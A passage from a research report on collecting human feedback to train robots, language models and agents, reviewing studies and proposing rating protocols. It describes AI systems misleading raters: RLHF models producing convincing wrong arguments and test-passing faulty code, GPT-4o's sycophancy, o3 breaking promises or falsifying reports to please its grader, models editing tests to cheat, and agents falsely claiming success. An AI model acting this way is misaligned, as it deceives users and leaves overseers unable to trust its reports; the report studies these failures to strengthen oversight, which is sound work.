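Moving from the policy that is truly best to the one that looks best to the rater raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which requires $E^+$ to rise (deceptive inflation) or $E^-$ to fall (overjustification).

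### What the theory assumes about raters

The theorem assumes a single rater with fixed values, who could judge any course of events correctly if they saw all of it. When they see only part, they assign probabilities to what they missed, and these can be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the rater votes consistently, apart from the random error in the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the same events always give the rater the same view. Lang and colleagues call their model of the rater optimistic and expect real people to cause problems at least as bad.

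The rater's belief also doesn't depend on which policy produced the log. If the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, average apparent value would equal average true value. In the example, a rater who knew that the assistant always tried CUDA and always hid errors would treat any log that mentioned only the drivers as a failure. Nobody knows a large model that well, but this is another reason to show raters a fair sample of the current policy's behaviour before they vote.

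The theory assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, so it does not cover policies that describe their own work to the rater. A language model can write that the installation went well, which gives it another way to raise its apparent value.

If a team knew what its raters believed, it could correct for their limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four small settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three settings, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because the votes lack some information. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so a team can't learn how the rater values each case, even from unlimited votes.

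Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same idea to the robot hand. If a rater approves a clip because they believe the robot grasped the ball, the approval should count in favour of grasping balls, and placing the hand in front of the ball should earn nothing. To make this more practical, they describe beliefs in terms of a few features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, instead of whole sequences of events. The team still has to know what the rater believed and what really happened. A simulator can show what happened. To infer what the rater believed, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models, but their paper is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

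### Does training make people worse judges?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems.

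For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

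They then took 250 questions from each task and asked people whether the models' outputs from before and after training were correct. For the passages, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code and write their own tests. Correct verdicts earned higher pay. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

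| Task and training reward | Outputs approved | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the first reward, raters ended up wrong on 58.5% of the passage questions, which is worse than chance. The raters don't seem to have put in less effort, since the programming raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

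After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote, while its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so raters relied more on tests. When answering questions about the passages, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

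When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A critique of the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and finds that the passage task was nearly impossible to learn. The software cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and classified about 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't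 check it against the story.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. If the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the policy can improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new set-up but cut the stories again, accuracy barely rose above chance. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. It doesn't fully explain the original failure, because the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return with the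 cut stories. Something else in the new set-up, perhaps the newer model, had removed it.

The original team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. That situation is reasonable to study, but the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

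Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Their results undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF makes a model more persuasive without making it more correct. But the results do not show whether the improved model would mislead people on the 28% of questions it still got wrong, which is the effect reported in the last column of the table.

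The programming result holds up better. The software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But only ten students judged the programs, the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the reward came from two tests instead of human votes. The experiment suggests that a policy trained to pass the checks people usually make can produce errors those checks miss.

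### When users supply the feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It published no experiment separating the effects of the changes, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

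ChatGPT users' ratings differ from the preference comparisons in the rest of this report. A user rates one reply in their own conversation, without instructions, and may press thumbs-up because the reply was pleasant. Paid raters follow instructions, usually compare two samples and have no personal stake in the answer. The episode is therefore good evidence about the risks of training on users' approval but much weaker evidence about paid raters, a distinction Chandna and colleagues also draw.

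The users could read every word of the replies, but they couldn't see the later effect of taking bad advice or of having their anger encouraged. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. It has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

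### Policies that can represent their grader

Unlike the robot hand, which had no concept of the people judging it, a language model can learn about its judges from its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models act on what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automatic process that scores their work during training.

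A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically when users and grader want the same thing. The researchers therefore had to separate the two. Stating a conflict in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may recognise it as a test. Instead, they generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the behaviour $f$:

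$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{grader wants the opposite})$$

In both conditions, the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants, so a positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences. The documents describe only each party's preferences and never show an AI system acting on them, so the model can't copy an example.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but can't complete its programming work without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

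| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any of the documents. After learning that the grader valued honesty, it almost stopped breaking the promise, even though the same documents presented leadership as wanting the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

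The team also tested the model on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions of the model sided with the grader more often, whether the conflict was with OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional European law. Behaviour changed much less over training when the conflict was between two of those other parties. This makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, although the increase was weaker on some tasks.

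To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the gap identified that party. It usually did, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four task sets. The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader was a program, so the study doesn't show that models treat beliefs about paid raters the same way.

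### What changes when the policy knows about the grader

The robot's trick depended on one camera angle. When the white lines exposed the false grasp, raters voted against it, and the policy could find another trick only by chance. By contrast, a policy that represents its grader can work out what would score well on a task it has never seen. Højmark and colleagues found some evidence of such a general tendency in two models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both on programming tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The documents about coding style contained nothing about editing tests, yet they moved the cheating models further towards the grader's preference than they moved the original models. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

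Good behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. A robot that has learned to close its hand around a ball will do so whether or not anyone is watching, because it can't detect whether it is being watched. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The other condition shows that its honesty depended on what the grader seemed to reward, but someone who saw only the runs where it had learned that honesty was rewarded might call it honest.

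Adding a new check may therefore teach a policy what the team checks without changing how it acts elsewhere. A policy that correctly predicts the grader's preference will also score well on more varied examples, which are the usual remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong goal. Its reward therefore doesn't distinguish it from a policy with the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues expect this to make safety training less effective, though their experiments didn't test that.

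A policy can mislead people, however, even if its reasoning never mentions the grader. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study could become harder to judge just because training favoured code that passed simple tests. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked well on a model that another group had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. A detector for planned deception may miss a policy that misleads people without planning to.

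### How far better views and later checks help

The best remedy depends on why the rater was fooled. A rater who can't see behind a robot's hand needs another view. If a rater has only three minutes to check a long passage, the text may contain all the evidence they need, but they need more time to use it.

| Remedy | Robot motion | Written answers and code |
|---|---|---|
| Extra view | Depth lines, a second camera | Source text, hidden error messages |
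| Tools | Contact sensors, simulator logs | Search, harder tests, a critic model |
| More time | Helps with details visible in the video | Helps with long sources and complicated code |
| Later outcome | Lift the object and see whether it rises | See whether the code or advice worked |

For robots, extra views can be cheap and decisive. The white lines made the false grasp visible, and a second camera should do the same. Each addition exposes only certain tricks, so the team has to keep looking for new tricks. In text, the comparison between cut and full stories shows how much access to the source can matter. But Chandna and colleagues gave the story to the policy as well as the reward model, so the result doesn't isolate how much a better view helps the judge.

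If full views are hard to obtain, Lang and colleagues suggest combining them with easier partial ones, but a few full views may not be enough. In the installation example, a hidden error appears to score −2 in the log and −5 in a full view, while a visible error appears to score −4 in both. If the reward model averages the two kinds of judgment, hiding errors scores higher unless full views make up at least two-thirds of the judgments. Teams should therefore give full views extra weight wherever the two kinds disagree.

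Raters can use a simulator's contact log to check whether the hand touched the ball. They can also check code by running tests, but this is reliable only if the tests are good. Wen and colleagues' raters could run the programs, but they still approved nearly half of the wrong ones after the policy was trained, because it had learned to pass simple tests like theirs. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, and training the policy on all of them made this much less common. For most written answers there is no complete set of tests, and search results or a critic model can be wrong.

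More time wouldn't help raters spot the false grasp, because the image doesn't contain the depth information they need. It should help readers of long passages, since the benchmark's answer key came from people without a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so we can't tell from their study how much extra time would be enough.

**Later outcomes.** Asking the robot to lift the object is quick and hard to fake, at least if the camera can see the object rise. With advice, it may take months to learn whether it was good, and other events affect the result. The shopping assistants described earlier gave better advice when simulated customers saw the outcome before rating them, which supports waiting for the outcome where possible. The outcome should come from a record the policy can't edit, because an agent that reports its own success can mislead the rater again.

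Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters ask the policy about what they can't see. A robot controller like the one from 2017 can't answer, and a language model may have learned to give answers that raters like. The problem of making such answers reliable is still unsolved.

A team can test a remedy, such as a new view or tool for raters, with Wen and colleagues' measure. The team saves an early and a late version of the policy, uses a simulator log or an untimed expert to find tasks that both versions fail, and asks raters to judge the results without telling them which version produced each one. If raters approve more of the late version's failures, the policy has become better at misleading them. Half of the raters should have the new view or tool, so that the team can see whether it reduces this increase. If the policy may be able to recognise the test, the team should also vary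 what the policy has learned about its grader, because it may mislead raters less often when it expects a check.

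## Collecting feedback on a language agent's work

Agent transcripts share some problems with robot clips and some with written answers, and these problems are often worse in transcripts.

| | Robot clip | Written answer | Agent transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Many, within a second or two | Usually treated as a single decision | Often dozens |
| Changing state | Each movement changes what the robot faces next | Nothing changes outside the text | Commands change files, accounts and web pages |
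| Hidden events | Grip force, or whatever the hand blocks from view | Facts that the rater would have to look up | Errors missing from the log, or files that the rater never opens |
| Time to judge | Seconds | Up to several minutes | From a minute to half an hour |
| Persuasion | Only through how the movement looks | Confident wording | The agent explains its own steps and reports its own success |
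| Expertise | Little for a fall, more for a good decision | Depends on the subject | Depends on the subject and the tools |

In the first three rows a transcript is closer to a clip, and in the last three it is closer to a written answer.

Developers still seem to make little use of votes on transcripts in training. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, developers had not yet widely used preferences over multi-turn exchanges to train language models. Most evidence on how people judge agents comes from studies designed to rank agents or test automatic judges.

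### Judging success and choosing between runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents doing tasks on websites, from shopping to IT administration. Six experts who research web agents reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning. For each run, they judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. When two experts judged the same run, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

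Studies of other kinds of agent found similar agreement. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students could play a video of each phone agent's run and inspect it step by step, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether an agent had fully completed a desktop task in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent. Percentages like these can overstate agreement, because two people will agree on most runs if nearly all are obvious failures. After a correction for chance, agreement in the desktop study was between 0.77 and 0.88.

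Preference comparisons are harder to agree on. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people typed in their own tasks and watched two anonymous agents attempt each one on identical virtual computers. They then chose the better agent or declared a tie, and marked whether each agent had done the task correctly. After filtering, 2,201 votes from 1,058 people remained. When three people separately judged a sample of 100 runs, their agreement, again corrected for chance, was 0.78 for correctness, 0.72 for preference and 0.68 for safety.

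Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller study of the same type, *BrowserArena*, with 109 tasks on the open web. They asked new raters to judge 25 of the pairs again. Two raters gave the same answer 57.6% of the time, and 83% of the time when ties were left out, so much of the disagreement was over whether two runs were close enough to call equal.

Correctness was the best predictor of the votes in Wang and colleagues' study. When both agents were correct, people did not consistently prefer the shorter or faster run. They sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request and tried to correct itself. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none or many. This doesn't prove that asking helped, because the highest-ranked agent was among those that asked useful questions and may have won for other reasons. *DSArena* (2026)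 extends this kind of voting to data science, where people judge both the agent's analysis and its finished report and give reasons for their votes.

The time people spent varied widely. Anupam and colleagues' new raters took an average of 57 seconds per pair. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) took 8 to 12 minutes per run to look for hallucinations by industrial agents. In *Counsel* (2026), checking the errors an automatic judge had flagged took people about 20 minutes per run on one set of tasks and 30 minutes on data-analysis code. Nobody can read two long transcripts closely in 57 seconds, so raters probably based the fastest votes on the animated replay and the agent's final answer.

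### How many failures reviewers catch

Reviewers who agree that an agent succeeded may all have missed the same failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work to test whether people would find them. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the provided checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

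Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. The rate was 17% for the six beginners and 57% for the seven advanced programmers, but these groups are small. It also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is of little use for predicting how often people would fix other defects. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be the time spent making the repair.

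The participants who missed defects had usually checked something. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Across all 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check in 65, but their main line of checking produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and they misread the evidence in five of those. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

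Participants noticed at least 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%. If raters in a preference comparison noticed defects at the same rate, the reward model would get a weak signal. By the formula for planted failures given earlier, a correct program would get about 73% of the votes against a defective one, assuming the defect made the program look no better.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an agent that operates a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent on several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a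 log that listed three items added to a shopping cart when the browser showed only two.

The researchers then redesigned the display and tested it on 12 new people, who judged finished answers with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The new display listed the task's requirements with tick marks, stated the agent's assumptions and linked both to the relevant screenshots. People averaged just under four minutes on each answer with either display. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came from accepting two more correct answers.

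People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. In the new display, a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't. That may explain some of the false confidence, although the study is too small to be sure.

Most everyday reviewing is probably less careful than this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

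### Feedback on steps is harder to give

Feedback on single steps should give a training algorithm more information than one vote on a whole run, but people often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students read failed runs and marked the step they thought had caused the failure. Two students chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

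*ATBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs, and their labels matched the benchmark's final labels more often on what harm the run caused than on how the agent had gone wrong.

| What people judged | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a run succeeded | Lù and colleagues | 89% |
| Which of two runs was better, leaving out ties | Anupam and colleagues | 83% |
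| What harm an unsafe run caused | *ATBench* | 80–88%, with reference labels |
| How an unsafe run went wrong | *ATBench* | 60–72%, with reference labels |
| Which step caused a failure | *LongRCA Bench* | 40% |

A gap of more than 20 steps is a real disagreement about what happened. Some of the difference in agreement between the studies is still expected, because they used different runs and a question with dozens of possible answers will always produce less agreement than a yes-or-no question. But if an agent misreads a date at step 8 and skips a chance to check it at step 35, one reader may reasonably blame step 8 and another step 35.

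*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports much better agreement, between 0.78 and 0.94 after correcting for chance, on labels such as where a chain of errors begins. Its 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents contained more than 63,000 steps, which would take over 260 hours to read at 15 seconds a step. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels, and two people checked every draft. Seeing the same draft may have made their answers more similar. *Beyond Final Answers* hid the automatic judge's verdict from its reviewers to avoid this effect, and they agreed with the judge only 60% to 65% of the time.

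*iOSWorld* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of whole-run and step-level judging, though it used an automatic judge rather than people. A language model that was given a phone agent's complete run agreed with human annotators about success 89% of the time, or 0.77 after correcting for chance, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for a version that judged each screenshot separately. The second version gave too much credit for partial progress because it counted a requirement as met if any screenshot showed evidence of it. If an agent set an alarm and later deleted it, for example, the screenshot of the alarm would still count. The lower score is partly due to how the researchers combined the steps, and a stricter rule might have done better.

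Anupam and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback from the same people. Each user voted, marked whether every step had achieved the goal that the agent set for it, and explained what went wrong when a step failed. The researchers grouped these explanations and found three recurring problem areas, including closing pop-up banners. In follow-up tests, the model DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about having closed banners, which it could not see because it did not process images. The same model had ranked first in the users' votes. A ranking of five models from 109 votes is somewhat unreliable, but the users' explanations led the researchers to a problem that the ranking did not reveal. Marking steps this way can still miss bad goals, because users judge each step only by whether it achieved the goal the agent set.

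No published experiment appears to have split raters' time between whole runs and segments, trained a language agent on each set of votes, and compared the results. The findings on clip length therefore remain untested on language agents.

No one seems to have trained a tool-using agent on people's votes on its transcripts, treating those votes as judgments of regret. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) adapted a popular method of training directly on preferences, designed for single answers, to runs of many turns. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* replaces reward with regret in a method of that type, but its argument concerns how a model's written solution compares with the best available one. Knox and colleagues extended their interpretation of scores as advantages to multi-turn chat, but only in theory.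 Kim and colleagues' method of learning how much each moment counts also appears not to have been tried on language agents using human votes.

### What 100 hours of reading buys

Suppose each run has 60 steps and a rater needs 15 seconds to read a step. One run takes 15 minutes and a pair takes 30, so 100 hours of rating yields 200 comparisons of whole runs. If the team shows six-step segments instead, a pair takes three minutes and 100 hours yields 2,000 comparisons.

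The tenfold gain is an overestimate, because raters also need to learn the background to each pair. If that takes three minutes, a segment comparison takes six minutes and the team gets 1,000 of them. The number of whole-run comparisons falls only from 200 to about 180.

The two kinds of vote also miss different failures.

| Failure | Comparing whole runs | Comparing six-step segments |
|---|---|---|
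| One harmful command | Easy to overlook among 60 steps, or to forgive if the result is good | Visible if the segment includes it |
| Stopping too early | Visible at the end | Missed, because each segment looks fine |
| Acting without permission | Visible if the rater remembers what the user allowed | Unclear if the user's reply falls outside the segment |
| A mistake that the agent later repairs | The rater sees the repair | The rater penalises the mistake as if it had lasted |
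| Slow drift away from the task | Visible by comparing the request with the result | Missed |

Lù and colleagues give an example of the second failure. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped without buying it. Searching, comparing prices and adding the item were all sensible steps, so a person would notice the failure only by comparing the end of the run with the request. The automatic judge in that case also missed it.

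Repairs are a problem for six-step segments because they can come much later than the mistake. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* had annotators mark both the step that caused a failure and the step at which the agent first recognised it. When these are more than five steps apart, no segment contains both.

Cutting runs into random segments doesn't increase the number of rare mistakes raters see, since the total number of steps they read stays the same. Suppose each run has 60 steps, and one run in 20 contains a single harmful command. In 200 comparisons of whole runs, raters read 400 runs and see about 20 harmful commands. In 2,000 comparisons of six-step segments, each from a different run, they read 4,000 segments. About one segment in 200 includes a harmful command, so they again see about 20. The command is easier to notice among six steps than among 60, however.

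Choosing which segments to show makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the harmful command is always irreversible, such as a deletion, and each run has one irreversible step that software can find. The team can then centre every segment on that step, and the 4,000 segments will include about 200 harmful commands. Even with three minutes per pair set aside for background, raters would see about 100 of them, compared with 18 in whole runs. This takes thousands of runs, but producing runs usually costs much less than having people read them.

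A reward model trained only on these segments would learn little about ordinary work or about finishing the job. Half of the 100 hours could go to about 90 comparisons of whole runs and the other half to 500 comparisons of chosen segments. An even split is only a starting point, and nobody has tested which split is best.

### A protocol for agent transcripts

The evidence supports the following procedure, although much of that evidence comes from robots and text. Each step has a note in brackets giving its basis.

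1. **Check the final state by machine where possible (tested on agents).** Software should compare the files, database or shopping cart with what the user asked for, and also list everything else that the agent changed. Raters need to see what the check covered as well as its verdict. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants explained that when the tests passed, they had assumed the code was correct.

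2. **Show the recorded actions beside the agent's summary (tested on agents, with disappointing results).** Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display saved little time and did not help people catch more wrong answers. Its tick marks came from the agent's own account, so a sensible next attempt would take them from an independent record, such as the browser's state. A video replay is not enough either. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent used code or other tools behind the scenes, its errors could be invisible in the replay of the screen.

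3. **Choose segments around irreversible steps (inferred from robot clips and general advice on overseeing agents).** *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists money transfers, deletion, handling of passwords and other credentials, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders as actions that need explicit oversight. Besides any request for permission, the segment should include the action's visible effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting people review a logical unit of work as one batch, so that they can judge related actions together. That is a better way to set the length than a fixed number of steps.

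4. **Ask separately about the result and the decisions (partly tested on agents).** Lù and colleagues' experts answered separate questions about success and side effects, so they could mark a run as successful and still record that the agent had bought things nobody asked for. Whether people can set the result aside when they judge a decision is a different matter, and the only direct tests used the delivery-van game. For important cases, the safer course is to give the two questions to different raters, as in the database example.

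5. **Repeat some pairs and plant some failures (planting tested on coding agents, repeats inferred from robots and text).** Ten repeated comparisons of whole runs take five hours, so most repeats should use segments. Telling raters what they missed may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often in the second half, but their checks were more to the point. Practice could also explain the improvement.

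6. **Collect fresh judgments as the policy changes (inferred from games and simulated robots).** A better agent will find new ways to fail, and its reviewers may also become less alert. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the effect is real, raters of a very reliable agent will need planted failures to keep them looking.

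For step 3, the team can make the comparison fairer by saving a copy of the agent's environment just before the risky step and running the agent from that copy several times. The segments being compared then start from the same situation, like two answers to one prompt, and the rater has to learn the background only once. Robotics teams can do the same by resetting a simulator. This method works only if the environment can be copied, which rules out most live websites, and none of the studies covered here tried it with human votes on agents.

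### When a program can check the result

Many agent tasks may need few human preferences. If a program can check whether the code works or the right item is in the cart, it can score every run with almost no human effort, and a persuasive final report won't affect the score.

The checks can be wrong when their rules are flawed, though. Lù and colleagues compared the official checks of several web-agent benchmarks with experts' verdicts. The checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful, and the experts judged about 16% of the passed runs to be failures. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Such errors can change which agent looks better. On one benchmark, the checks ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by nine percentage points.

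Language models are more flexible judges, but no judge in the same study was right more than 70% of the time when it called a run successful. Some accepted an agent's false account of its work, including one agent's claim to have applied a search filter when no filter was on. These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably much better, but a team still has to test its judge on runs in which the agent's report is wrong.

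A judge can also try out the product, as in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), where an AI agent operates the finished product and a reward model scores it using a record of what happened. This brought the scores closer to human preferences, and it worked best when the agent could respond to what it saw instead of following a fixed script. The method still needed people, because the reward model learned from 20,160 human preference pairs.

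Arena built its earlier leaderboards on pairwise votes, but it now ranks agents by analysing how millions of real working sessions go. Nobody has to read two transcripts, but signals from users carry the same risk that OpenAI encountered with thumbs-up ratings. Training is also a more demanding use of such signals than a leaderboard.

Checking the result doesn't cover how the agent reached it. A coding agent can pass every test after deleting a backup, copying a password into a public file or ignoring an instruction to ask first. The team can write checks for the hazards it has thought of, and the list of unexpected changes from step 1 will reveal some others. Someone has to judge whether an unexpected change was reasonable, which often depends on what the user would have wanted.

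Combining the check with human votes reduces how much people have to read. If half of an agent's runs pass the check, about 500 of 1,000 random pairs will have one run that passes and one that fails. The check can settle most of these, since people usually prefer the correct run. Human votes are most useful for the 250 or so pairs in which both runs pass, because those runs differ only in process and quality. Reading those 250 pairs takes 125 hours at the rate above, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. A person should also look at any pair in which the passing run changed something outside the task, because a run that failed without doing harm may be better.
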